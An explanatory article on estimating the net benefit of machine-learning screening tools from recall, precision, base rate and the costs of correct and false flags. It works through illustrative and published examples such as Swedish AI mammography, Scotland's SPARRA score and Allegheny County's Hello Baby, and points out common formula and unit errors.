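# Estimating the net benefit of machine-learning screening tools

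## What a screening tool produces and what the estimate needs

A machine-learning screening tool is a statistical model that identifies the people in a population who are most likely to have or develop some condition. Its developers fit the model to past records with known outcomes. For each new person, the model calculates a risk score, usually a probability between 0 and 1, and flags everyone whose score is at or above a cut-off. A person then has to act on the flag by ordering a test, making a phone call or offering a service. The net benefit of the tool is what this action gains when the flag is correct, minus the costs of false alarms and of the system itself. A flag that nobody acts on costs money and gains nothing, so the estimate has to start from the action.

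Such tools are already used at scale in different fields. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues tested an AI system in Swedish breast screening that sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious findings. In Scotland, general practitioners can look up a patient's SPARRA score, which estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Liley, Bohner and colleagues present the score's fourth version in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ranks newborns by their risk of maltreatment to decide which families get the most intensive tier of its Hello Baby prevention programme, as Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues explain in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize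 Families for Prevention Services* (2025).

The cut-off can be a fixed score or a position in a ranking. Hello Baby uses a ranking and counts the top 5% of births as high risk, which suits a programme with few places.

### The four outcomes

No cut-off separates cases from non-cases perfectly, so "there will always be false positives and false negatives" (WHO, *When is screening for cancer the right course of action*, 2022). Everyone the tool screens falls into one of four groups. True positives are cases that the tool flags, false positives are non-cases that it flags, false negatives are cases that it does not flag, and true negatives are non-cases that it does not flag.

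Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have the condition. It flags 600, and 120 of them are real cases.

| Illustrative example | Real case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 480 (false positives) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 9,320 (true negatives) | 9,400 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four ratios come out of this table. Medicine and machine learning have different names for most of them.

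- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the screened population that has, or will have, the condition: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of all real cases that the tool flags: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who are real cases: 120 of 600, or 20%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool leaves unflagged: 9,320 of 9,800, or about 95.1%. One minus specificity, here about 4.9%, is the false-positive rate.

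People confuse recall and precision, which have the same numerator, the 120 true positives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish them by what is already known. Recall is the proportion of people known to be cases whom the tool flagged. Precision is the proportion of flagged people who turn out to be cases, which fits the position of a doctor who knows that her patient was flagged but not whether the patient is a case.

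The abstract of the Hello Baby paper swaps precision and recall. It gives a recall of 19.93% and a precision of 54.10%, but the text explains that child protective services removed 19.9% of the flagged children from their homes by age three, and that these children made up 54.0% of all removals. By the usual definitions, the first figure is the precision and the second is the recall. The test data held 13,155 births, so the top 5% is about 658 children, and a precision of 54% would mean about 356 correct flags. But at the county's rate of 18 removals per 1,000 births, there were only about 240 removals to find. Using the printed labels in a net-benefit estimate would therefore credit the tool with more correct flags than there were removals.

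A high specificity does not guarantee a high precision either. Van Calster and his co-authors use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a cut-off of 10%, it flagged 578 of 894 women, 414 of them correctly, which is a precision of 72%. It left 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours unflagged, which is a specificity of 64%. The illustrative tool has a higher specificity, 95%, but its precision is only 20%, mostly because of the base rate. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had a malignant tumour, so there were few non-cases per case to produce false alarms, whereas the illustrative tool screens 49 non-cases for every case.

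All of these ratios also depend on what counts as a case and how long the follow-up lasts. False negatives are hard to count because an unflagged person usually gets no further test. In the Swedish trial, the researchers followed the women for two years. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI support found 338 cancers and another 82 came to light during the follow-up, so recall was 338 out of 420, or about 80%. A longer follow-up would probably have revealed more missed cancers and lowered the recall. In Hello Baby, the recorded outcome is a child's removal from the home, which Vaithianathan and her co-authors treat as a proxy for abuse and neglect that mostly goes unobserved. A child whose neglect no agency ever notices is counted as a non-case.

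### Why accuracy misleads when cases are rare

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly. In the illustrative example, that is 120 true positives plus 9,320 true negatives out of 10,000 people, or 94.4%. A rule that flags nobody would find none of the 200 real cases but would still be 98% accurate, because it would classify the other 9,800 people correctly.

The same thing happens with real data. In the AI-supported group of the Swedish trial, screening or follow-up found cancer in 420 of 53,043 women. A rule that called every mammogram clear would have been right for 99.2% of the women. The actual screening, with a specificity of 98.5% and 82 missed cancers, was right for about 98.4%. Judged by accuracy alone, not screening would therefore look better than screening.

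Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Compared with flagging nobody, the illustrative tool makes 120 classifications right that had been wrong and 480 wrong that had been right, which accuracy treats as a loss of 360. Flagging people improves accuracy only if more than half of the flags are correct, and very few tools that look for rare conditions come near that. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that using accuracy is equivalent to treating a false positive and a false negative as equally harmful. It gives criminal sentencing as a case where hardly anyone would accept this, since it equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. The paper also reports a language-model review of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, in which accuracy was still the most common measure at the two that do not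 specialise in health.

Switching to another error rate does not solve the problem. A tool that flags everyone has perfect recall, and one that flags only the few people with the most obvious signs can have very high precision. Error rates measure how often each kind of mistake happens, but not how bad each mistake is or how valuable each correct flag is. The same 480 false alarms may be acceptable if each one leads to a phone call and intolerable if each one leads to surgery, so nobody can decide whether to use the tool from the rates alone.

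In Hello Baby, for instance, a flag leads to an offer of support. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* describes a voluntary programme in which a family engagement specialist and a social worker contact the families with the most complex needs. Vaithianathan and her co-authors think a false positive is unlikely to harm the family, though it can take a scarce place from another family. A false positive from ADNEX can lead to advanced surgery for a benign tumour.

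### The inputs

The estimated net benefit is the number of true positives times the value of each, minus the number of false positives times the cost of each, minus the fixed cost.

| Input | Illustrative value | Usual origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | Records of the population that the tool will screen |
| Recall | 60% | A test on data that the developers did not use for training |
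| Precision | 20% | The same test, if the base rate matches |
| Benefit per detected case (*b*) | $5,000 | Studies of the treatment and of the loss it averts |
| Cost per false alarm (*c*) | $500 | Costs of follow-up, including those that fall on the person flagged |
| Fixed cost | Left open | Contracts, maintenance and staff budgets |

The first three describe the tool and the population, and the last three come from other sources. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It takes the base rate directly from the dataset, but the costs of an event and of an intervention have to come from domain knowledge, published estimates or assumed scenarios. For people who lack those costs, the paper suggests estimating only the ratio between them. The ratio is often enough to compare two models, but a hospital can't use it to work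 out whether the gain covers a licence fee, because it doesn't give the gain in dollars.

Other published models list different inputs, but these are mostly different ways of expressing the same quantities. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on screening for the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, uses specificity where the table above has precision; either can be calculated from the other, given the base rate and recall. It also sets a separate cost for each of the four outcomes, though two values are enough because only the differences between costs matter. The benefit of a detected case is the cost of a false negative minus the cost of a true positive, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of a false positive minus the cost of a true negative. The paper's fixed cost applies to every person screened, flagged or not.

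The value of *b* depends on how often detecting a case averts the loss, which people often forget. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes that 35% of the hospital visits in question are preventable, and counts deployment, annual maintenance and the extra nurses who contact patients as costs of the model. Liley and colleagues assume 20% for emergency admissions in Scotland. Neither group measured its figure in a trial of its own tool.

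The fixed cost is on the invoice, so it is the easiest input to find, but it may well be the least important. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a review of the economics of AI in health care, cites a model of the UK breast screening programme in which, under one scenario, the AI was not cost-effective at any price per scan. If that holds even at a price close to zero, the problem must be in the care that patients receive after the tool flags them.

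### The comparison

Net benefit is always relative to an alternative, so the estimate has to specify that alternative, which should usually be current practice.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical case in which this choice decides the result. A hundred men have raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, and 25 of them have an aggressive tumour. Current practice is to biopsy all of them. A new marker flags 72 men, 22 of whom have an aggressive tumour, so biopsying only those men would spare 25 others an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers. If a urologist would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, the threshold probability is 10%, and a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. The three missed cancers then count as much as 27 unnecessary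 biopsies, more than the 25 avoided, so the marker is slightly worse than current practice, even though it looks excellent compared with doing no biopsies.

A weak comparator causes the opposite error. *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence* compares the value of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments with that of phoning every patient. A missed scan costs about £150, a reminder costs £6, and a reminder prevents about a third of the absences it targets. Calling a patient who would otherwise not come therefore saves roughly £50 before the cost of the call, so phoning everyone loses money wherever fewer than about 12% of patients would miss their appointment. In a clinic where only 5% would, a model that flagged nobody would save about £3.50 per appointment compared with phoning everyone. The remedy is to compare the tool with every cheap alternative,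 including doing nothing, and report its advantage over the best of them.

The Swedish trial had a demanding comparator, the standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In groups of almost equal size, AI-supported reading found 338 cancers at screening and standard reading found 262, with false-positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4%. About 76 of the 338 detections can therefore be attributed to the AI, and the other 262 to mammography and the radiologists.

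In Scotland, the alternative to the new score is an older version. Public Health Scotland already calculates SPARRA monthly for about 80% of residents, according to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. Liley and colleagues compared the 50,000 people each version ranked highest and found about 4,000 more eventual admissions in the new version's list. On their assumption that 20% of admissions are avoidable, doctors who wanted to avert 3,000 admissions would have to intervene with about 1,500 fewer patients if they used the new version. The benefit of the upgrade is therefore about 1,500 fewer interventions, because the old score could also have helped doctors avert the 3,000 admissions with more work.

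Vaithianathan and her co-authors compared the Hello Baby model with two simple rules for choosing roughly 5% of families. One rule chose at random from families on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and the other chose mothers aged 19 or under. The children whom the model picked were 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from maltreatment or a similar cause, compared with 2.8 to 3.3 times for the simple rules. The model clearly did better, but these rules are a weak comparison. A county that already relies on referrals from midwives or social workers would need to know how many of the same families those referrals reach.

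## Building the estimate from recall, precision and base rate

Recall, precision and the base rate determine how many correct flags and false alarms a tool produces in a population of known size. Multiplying the correct flags by *b* and the false alarms by *c* converts the counts into money. Published formulas arrange these steps in several ways, which causes errors only if someone combines the benefit from one formula with the cost from another.

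### From a population to a sum of money

Suppose a tool screens *N* people at a base rate of π, so that *N* × π of them are real cases. Multiplying that by recall gives the cases that the tool flags:

true positives = *N* × π × recall

Dividing the true positives by precision gives the number of people flagged, and subtracting the true positives from it leaves the false ones:

false positives = true positives × (1 − precision) / precision

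The last fraction is the number of false alarms per correct flag. It is 1 at a precision of 50%, 4 at 20% and 19 at 5%, so it climbs steeply once precision gets low. With both counts in hand, the estimate is:

net benefit = *b* × true positives − *c* × false positives − fixed costs

In the illustrative example, each of the 120 true positives brings a benefit of $5,000, for a total of $600,000, and each of the 480 false positives costs $500, for a total of $240,000. The net benefit is $360,000 before fixed costs. There are four false positives for every true positive, and together they cost $2,000, which leaves a net benefit of $3,000 per true positive.

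That $360,000 is also the most it is worth paying for the system, including maintenance and any staff whose cost does not vary with the number of flags. It comes to $36 per person screened, so if the vendor charged $40 per person, the result would be a net loss of $40,000. The $360,000 is measured against flagging nobody, so the limit is lower if the tool replaces something that already works. If doctors' own referrals already bring a net benefit of $200,000, replacing them with the tool is worth at most $160,000.

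The 80 missed cases do not appear in the formula because they would go unflagged with or without the tool. *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026), which values rules that flag suspect entries in a database, shows the same thing by comparing losses. It subtracts the loss that remains after acting on the flags from the loss from flagging nothing. With the illustrative figures, flagging nobody forgoes $5,000 on each of 200 cases, or $1,000,000. With the tool, the 80 missed cases forgo $400,000 and the false alarms cost $240,000, a total of $640,000. The difference is again $360,000, because the total number of cases cancels out.

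Subtracting the missed cases as well counts them twice. The National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information* (2005) notes that some authors write "benefit of true positive" where others write "burden of false negative". These are two names for the same quantity. Crediting the illustrative tool with $600,000 for the cases it finds and then charging it $400,000 for the ones it misses would give a net benefit of −$40,000, making a useful tool appear to lose money.

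Recall and the base rate enter the formula only as a product, which helps when missed cases are hard to count. Suppose that another 50 cases went unrecorded among the people whom the illustrative tool did not flag. The real base rate would be 2.5% and the real recall 48%, but the tool would still have found 120 cases, and following up the 600 flagged people would be enough to confirm this. The estimate can be wrong when the two figures come from different sources. For example, multiplying a recall of 60%, measured against recorded cases, by a base rate of 2.5% from a thorough survey gives 150 true positives, 30 more than the tool found.

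### Break-even precision

A flag gains *b* if it is correct and loses *c* if it is false, so the average flag is worth precision × *b* − (1 − precision) × *c*. Setting this to zero gives

break-even precision = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The illustrative tool breaks even at a precision of $500 / $5,500, or 9.1%. One flag in eleven has to be correct, because ten false alarms at $500 each cancel out one detection worth $5,000.

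Before fixed costs, net benefit equals the number of people flagged, times (*b* + *c*), times the gap between actual and break-even precision. In the illustrative example, 600 × $5,500 × 10.9 percentage points again gives $360,000. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, derives an equivalent expression for clinical models, with net benefit counted in true positives per patient instead of dollars. On that scale the illustrative tool scores 0.0072, because its 480 false alarms cancel the value of 48 of its 120 true positives, leaving the equivalent of 72 per 10,000 people, each worth $5,000.

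Hoessly also gives the condition for a tool to do better than flagging everyone, which is that the share of real cases among the people the tool doesn't flag must be below the same 9.1%. In the illustrative example, that share is 80 out of 9,400, or 0.9%, so the tool easily meets the condition. Flagging all 10,000 people would find every case but lose $3.9 million.

Only the ratio between *b* and *c* matters for the break-even point, so both can be measured in any shared unit. The National Research Council's appendix gives an example in years of life. Early detection of a slow-growing cancer gains half a year, and a false positive loses 0.05 years, perhaps because many of the people screened have severe lung disease. The ratio is ten to one, as in the illustrative example, so the break-even precision is again 9.1%. With 120 true and 480 false positives, the programme would gain a net 36 years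 of life.

Fixed costs raise the share of flags that must be correct for a system to break even. If the illustrative system cost $100,000 to run and still flagged 600 people, that share would be about 12.1%.

Hospital staff often set their own minimum precision for accepting an alert system, according to *Partial VOROS* (2025). If nurses insist on 20% because they think anything lower does more harm than good, they are treating the benefit of one detection as equal to the harm of four false alarms. If they insist on it because they have no time for more alerts, the minimum reflects their workload, and the hospital might do better to hire someone than to reject the tool.

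Break-even precision applies to the flagged group as a whole. A group with precision well above the 9.1% break-even can still include people near the cut-off whose own risk is 3%, and flagging them loses money. The test therefore shows whether using the tool at its present cut-off is better than not using it, but gives little information about whether that cut-off is a good one.

### A common shorthand and its error

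People often condense the estimate into one line:

recall × benefit − (1 − precision) × cost

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds, while one minus precision is the share of its flags that are wrong. The two shares have different denominators, which in the illustrative example are 200 real cases and 600 flags.

Entering *b* and *c* directly gives 0.6 × $5,000 − 0.8 × $500 = $2,600. The first term is in dollars per real case and the second is in dollars per flag, so multiplying the difference by a single count of people or flags does not give the total net benefit. Multiplying by the 200 cases gives $520,000 and multiplying by the 600 flags gives $1,560,000, and both are wrong.

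The shorthand is correct only if both of its money terms are totals. "Benefit" has to be the value of catching every case, 200 × $5,000 = $1,000,000, and "cost" has to be the total cost if every flag were false, 600 × $500 = $300,000. The net benefit is then 0.6 × $1,000,000 − 0.8 × $300,000 = $360,000.

The first total is fixed for a given population. The second depends on how many people the tool flags, which is *N* × π × recall / precision, so it changes with both recall and precision. An analyst who calculates $300,000 once and reuses it for other values of precision will get the wrong answer for each of them. The table holds the illustrative tool's recall at 60%.

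| Precision | Flagged | False positives | Actual net benefit | Shorthand with cost total fixed at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 180 | $510,000 | $420,000 |
| 20% | 600 | 480 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 1,080 | $60,000 | $330,000 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 2,280 | −$540,000 | $315,000 |

Halving precision to 10% removes five-sixths of the net benefit, but the shorthand estimate falls by only $30,000. At this recall, the estimate can never drop below $300,000, however many false alarms there are, so someone relying on it would approve a tool whose flags were almost all wrong. The shorthand also understates the value of improving precision.

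Changing recall causes the opposite problem. If a stricter cut-off halved recall to 30% and precision stayed at 20%, true positives and false alarms would both halve, and net benefit would halve to $180,000. The shorthand gives $60,000 because it still includes the cost of 480 false alarms when there would be only 240.

The confusion may come from a correct formula in rates that resembles the shorthand. In the version that Flores and colleagues use, net benefit per person is recall × base rate − false-positive rate × (1 − base rate) × a weight. The weight is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a detection, here 0.1. Unlike one minus precision, the false-positive rate is a share of all non-cases, so it is multiplied by their share of the population, just as recall is multiplied by the share who are cases. For the illustrative tool, the formula gives 0.012 − 0.0048 = 0.0072,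 which matches the figure above.

The error of leaving out the group sizes appears in published work. *A novel three-step approach to forecast firm-specific technology convergence opportunity* (2026), which predicts which technologies a company could combine, scores its models by multiplying the false-negative rate by a cost ratio and adding the false-positive rate, with lower scores being better. The formula omits the base rate, so it treats cases and non-cases as equally numerous unless someone adjusts the cost ratio to compensate. The illustrative tool has a false-positive rate of 4.9% and misses 40% of cases, and a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Its score is therefore 0.049 + 10 × 0.40, or about 4.05.

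A second illustrative tool misses only 30% of cases but has a false-positive rate of 10%. In the actual population it finds 140 cases and raises 980 false alarms, for a net benefit of $210,000, compared with $360,000 for the first tool. Its score of 3.1 is clearly better than the first tool's, but ranking the tools by this metric gives the wrong order because there are 49 non-cases for every case.

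### Charging everyone flagged, or only the false positives

An older formula avoids rates altogether. Salkever, Johnston and colleagues (2006), in *Using Target Efficiency to Select Program Participants and Risk-Factor Models*, wanted to choose children for a programme that prevents adult crime. Their "positives" are children who would become criminals as adults if nobody intervened. They write expected net benefit as

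*B* × true positives − *C* × everyone flagged

*B* is the average benefit of enrolling a positive child, and *C* is the cost of enrolling any child. Because *B* is an average over successes and failures, the programme need not succeed with every positive child. It is assumed to do nothing for children who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

This is the earlier formula with the costs grouped differently. Everyone flagged is either a true or a false positive, so the expression equals (*B* − *C*) × true positives − *C* × false positives. Here *b* is *B* − *C* and *c* is *C*.

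The paper's own figures confirm the conversion. *B* is $20,000 and *C* is $4,355, so *b* is $15,645. In the data that Salkever and colleagues used, 90 of 542 boys later went to prison. Enrolling all 542 would bring 90 × $20,000 − 542 × $4,355, a loss of $560,410, which is the figure they report. Counting *b* for each true positive and subtracting *C* for each false positive gives 90 × $15,645 − 452 × $4,355, the same loss. Enrolling everyone loses money because only 16.6% of the boys were positives, below the break-even precision of $4,355 / $20,000, or 21.8%.

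In the illustrative example, acting on a real case costs $1,000 but a false alarm costs only $500, as could happen if follow-up stopped once it had ruled a person out. To fit these unequal costs into the Salkever form, we charge $500 for each of the 600 flags and subtract the remaining $500 for each real case from the benefit of detecting it. The gross benefit of a detection is 0.30 × $20,000 = $6,000, so *B* is $5,500. The net benefit is 120 × $5,500 − 600 × $500 = $360,000.

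Mixing the two forms goes wrong in either direction:

- Using *b* = $5,000, which already includes the cost of acting, and then charging $500 for all 600 flags gives $300,000. The 120 real cases pay part of their cost twice.
- Using the gross $6,000 and charging only the 480 false positives gives $480,000. Nobody pays for acting on the real cases.

Salkever and colleagues make a similar mistake. In an endnote, they convert *B* and *C* into costs for the two errors, correctly taking *B* − *C* as the cost of a missed case. But they use $3,899 for *C* instead of $4,355. The $3,899 is the gross benefit per participant, from which they had calculated *B*. This makes the cost of a missed case $16,101 when it should be $15,645. The mistake is harmless here because they only needed a relative weight for a piece of software, and either figure gives 0.8 after rounding.

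The $3,899 came from an evaluation of a school programme in Seattle and was an average over positives and negatives together. To get $20,000 per true positive, Salkever and colleagues assumed that about 20% of the participants were positives and that all the benefit went to them, then divided $3,899 by 0.2 and rounded. The conversion was necessary, because if they had credited each true positive with only $3,899, even a perfect model would have lost $456 per child. But the evaluation did not report the share of positives, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. If only 10% had been positives, *B* would have been about $39,000 and the break-even precision would have halved to about 11%.

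The assumption that non-cases gain nothing is also doubtful for a programme of this type. Better teaching and parenting probably help some children who were never going to prison, just as a visit from Hello Baby may help a family whose child would have stayed at home anyway. Any such gain reduces *c*. If each false positive in the illustrative example gained $100 from the follow-up, *c* would fall to $400 and net benefit would rise by $48,000.

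Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, traces many of these mistakes to amounts measured from different baselines. His example is the cost table from a well-known German loan dataset. In the table, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and either correct decision costs 0. But the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so a refusal cannot cost 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

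Elkan shows the contradiction with two groups of four customers. In the first group, each customer falls in a different cell of the table. The bank loses 5 on the defaulter and earns 1 on the borrower who repays, for a net loss of 4. In the second group, all four borrow and repay, so the bank gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. Elkan recommends measuring benefits relative to the situation before the decision, which makes it harder to switch baselines by accident.

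A table like this still ranks two models correctly on the same applicants because it distorts both totals by the same amount. It fails when the mix of applicants changes or when someone reads the total as money the bank has lost.

### Two recent formulas in precision and recall

Newer papers tend to start from precision and recall because those are the figures that model developers report. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* compares the expected cost of an event with and without a model, and expresses the saving as a share of the original cost:

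return = recall × (*e* − *k* / precision)

Here *e* is the treatment effect and *k* is the cost of an intervention divided by the cost of the event. Dividing *k* by precision gives the cost of all the interventions needed to reach one real case. The break-even precision is *k* / *e*.

Like Salkever's formula, this one applies the intervention cost to every flag and assumes that only true positives benefit. It takes a single intervention cost, so the illustrative example needs an average. The 120 true positives at $1,000 and the 480 false positives at $500 average $600 per flag, which makes *k* 0.03. The return is 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 9%, and 9% of the $4 million that the 200 cases would otherwise cost is $360,000. The average is valid only at this precision, because a different mix of true and false positives would have a different average cost.

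The paper's tests set *e* to 1, meaning that the intervention always works, and *k* to 0.02, and the reported savings depend heavily on both values. For cardiac arrest in hospital, the best model had a recall of 42.5% and a precision of 4.4%, and the reported saving is 23%. If the intervention prevented only 30% of arrests, as in the illustrative example, the break-even precision would be 6.7% and the same model would raise costs by about 7%. The paper estimates that an arrest costs $30,000 to $70,000 and a call to the emergency team costs hundreds of dollars, so a *k* of 0.01 may be more accurate. With that value and the same 30% effectiveness, the model would save about 3%. For hospital readmissions, where precision was 36%, 30% effectiveness would reduce the reported saving from 43% to 11% with *k* still at 0.02. The published percentages can fairly be read as the most that these models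 could save at the assumed cost ratio.

The cybersecurity cost score makes a similar assumption less visibly. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, propose it as a replacement for the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall that takes no account of what the errors cost. Theirs is a measure of the cost of errors, so lower is better:

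cost score = (1 / precision − 1) × recall + *r* × (1 − recall)

The ratio *r* is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The first term is the number of false alarms per real case, and the second is the number of missed cases per real case, multiplied by *r*. Both terms now have the same denominator, which they did not in the shorthand.

With *r* = 10, the illustrative tool scores 4 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 6.4. Marwah and colleagues leave the population size, the base rate and the cost of a false alarm out of the score because they are constant within a dataset. Multiplying the score by 200 × $500 restores them and gives the $640,000 in remaining losses calculated earlier. A tool that flags nobody has a recall of zero, so it scores *r*, which is 10 here and corresponds to $1,000,000 in losses. Net benefit is the difference between the two scores, 3.6, times $100,000, or $360,000.

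Marwah and colleagues plot lines of equal cost against precision and recall. The line where the score equals *r* is horizontal, at the break-even precision of 1 / (1 + *r*), or 9.1% when *r* is 10. Below this line, raising recall at the same precision increases the total cost, because the extra false alarms cost more than the extra detections save.

The score assigns no cost to correct results. Acting on a real detection costs something and does not always avert the loss, so *r* has to be based on *b*, the benefit forgone when a case is missed, rather than on the whole loss. In the illustrative example, entering the full $20,000 for a missed case would make *r* 40 and the apparent net benefit $2,160,000, six times the correct figure. This mistake is probably very tempting in cybersecurity, where an attack can do enormous damage and an alert may come too late to stop much of it.

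Marwah and colleagues found that choosing cut-offs with their score instead of F1 reduced the cost of errors by 49% on average for models on five datasets. This is good evidence that F1 is a poor way to choose cut-offs when errors have unequal costs, but it doesn't show that the models were worth running. If a tool's errors cost $2,000,000 and a better cut-off saves 49% of that, the remaining $1,020,000 is still more than the $1,000,000 cost of flagging nobody in the illustrative population.

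Both formulas also hide the size of the problem. A return of 9% is worth five times as much where there are five times as many cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that measures that rescale by the balance of cases and non-cases change the effective value of a true positive from one population to another. Net benefit per person keeps that value fixed, but a perfect tool no longer scores 1. In the illustrative population it would score 0.02, the base rate. This seems a minor drawback when deciding whether to buy a tool.

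### A checklist of unit errors

The same illustrative net benefit of $360,000 looks very different depending on the denominator.

| Unit | Number | Net benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Person screened | 10,000 | $36 |
| Flag | 600 | $600 |
| Real case | 200 | $1,800 |
| Detected case | 120 | $3,000 |

Before adding or comparing any two figures, it is worth checking four things.

- Per person: does the figure cover everyone screened, or only those who received something? The Washington State Institute for Public Policy, or WSIPP, estimates that early-warning systems in schools lose $98 per participant. Before multiplying that by a number of students, an analyst has to find out whether a participant is any student whom the school monitors or only one whom it helps.
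- Per case: does the figure refer to all real cases or only to detected ones? Fred Hutch's *Expected harms and benefits of multi-cancer early detection tests*, an online calculator, asks for the reduction in deaths among people whom the test diagnoses early, and warns that this differs from the reduction among everyone screened. The illustrative intervention averts 30% of losses among detected cases, which is 18% among all 200 cases. Entering 18% as the treatment effect would apply recall twice and cut the net benefit to $72,000.
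- Per flag: can the tool flag the same person more than once? If the illustrative tool flagged each of the 480 non-cases three times and every flag led to a separate $500 follow-up, the false alarms would cost $720,000 and the tool would lose $120,000. Precision per alert and precision per person are then different numbers as well.
- Per year: do the benefits and costs cover the same period? Rembold (1998), in *Number needed to screen*, defines that number as the people who must be screened *for a given duration* to prevent one death or adverse event. Costs need a duration too. The rare-event paper quotes $500 to $600 per patient per year for one type of care after discharge and $236 per episode for another, and only the second can be set directly against the cost of a single readmission. If the illustrative base rate counts cases over two years, the $360,000 is $180,000 a year, and an annual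 licence at $200,000 costs more than the tool gains.

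## What a detected case is worth

The benefit per detected case has three parts:

*b* = loss per case × *e* − cost of acting

In the illustrative example, a real case results in an average loss of $20,000 if nobody intervenes. The intervention costs $1,000 and has a 0.30 probability of averting that loss, so *b* is 0.30 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $5,000.

Halving *e* to 0.15 cuts *b* to $3,000 − $1,000 = $2,000. The 120 true positives are then worth $240,000, which equals the cost of the 480 false alarms, so the net benefit is zero. The model's precision is still 20%, but the break-even precision has risen from 9.1% to $500 / $2,500 = 20%. If *e* were only 0.05, *b* would be zero, and the tool could not have a positive net benefit even with no false alarms.

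Each percentage point of *e* is worth $24,000 here, because 120 people each have $20,000 at stake. Raising *e* from 0.30 to 0.40 would add $240,000, as much as eliminating every false alarm, and better follow-up may well be cheaper than a perfect model. *The potential of real-time analytics to improve care for mechanically ventilated patients*, an economic model of a monitor that detects ineffective breathing efforts, reports a similar result. Costs depended heavily on the probability that the treatment works and only slightly on the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, although higher sensitivity did improve patients' health.

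The average cost of a case can be a misleading estimate of what preventing it is worth. According to *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, England had 5.3 million emergency admissions in 2012–13 at a cost of £12.5 billion, or roughly £2,400 each. A hospital that avoids one admission still pays for the ward and the staff, so it does not save £2,400 in cash. It gains a free bed, whose value depends on which patient uses it next.

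### Uptake, delay and cases found anyway

Since *e* is a probability that covers every real case the tool flags, it has to include everything that can go wrong between the flag and the outcome. Suppose a trial shows that the illustrative intervention averts half of the losses among people who receive it in time. If 80% of flagged cases accept the offer and staff reach 75% of those early enough, *e* is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.30. An analyst who used the trial's 0.50 would get a *b* of $9,000 and a net benefit of $840,000, more than twice the correct figure.

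The cost of acting may need a similar correction. If the published cost is $1,250 per treated patient, 80% of flagged patients accept treatment, and those who refuse cost nothing, the cost per flagged case is $1,000.

Delay affects the value of help even when it arrives in time, because the loss it prevents may be years away while the cost of acting is due now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a $20,000 loss five years away is worth about $17,250 today. That would lower *b* to about $4,175 and the illustrative net benefit to about $261,000. Some interventions also postpone a loss without preventing it. For example, a study that ends in February would count a patient as a success if the intervention delayed their hospital admission from January to March.

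Some of the detected cases would have been found without the tool. Suppose doctors would have identified 30 of the 120 true positives at the same stage and without extra false alarms. Only the other 90 then count as benefits of the tool, and its net benefit falls to $210,000. If the tool instead finds those 30 people earlier than the doctors would have, and this raises their *e* from 0.20 to 0.30, each gains $2,000. The cost of acting does not affect this gain because the doctors would have spent it too. The net benefit is then $270,000.

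*Knowing when digital adds value to health*, a framework for economic evaluations, recommends separating the prediction's contribution from that of the rest of the package. Its example is a system that reads scans for tuberculosis and may also capture records digitally and send automated messages. If the messages alone bring patients in for treatment sooner, a clinic could get that part of the benefit without buying the model.

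### The most an intervention can cost

A rough version of this calculation is possible before anyone installs a tool. Wyatt, Mohammed and Spilsbury (2024), in *IAPN*, propose that an intervention saves money only if

*I* < *A* × PPV / NNT

*I* is the cost of the intervention per flagged person, and *A* is the average cost of the event it should prevent. NNT, the number needed to treat, is how many people must receive the intervention to prevent one event.

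Their hypothetical general practice has 5,000 patients, and a tool flags the 2% at highest risk of an unplanned hospital admission. At a precision of 36%, 36 of these 100 people would be admitted within a year. With an NNT of 18, treating those 36 prevents two admissions, which saves the practice £4,000 at £2,000 each. But the practice cannot tell the 36 from the other 64, so it has to treat all 100. The intervention therefore saves money only if it costs less than £40 per patient, which is not much for a year of extra care.

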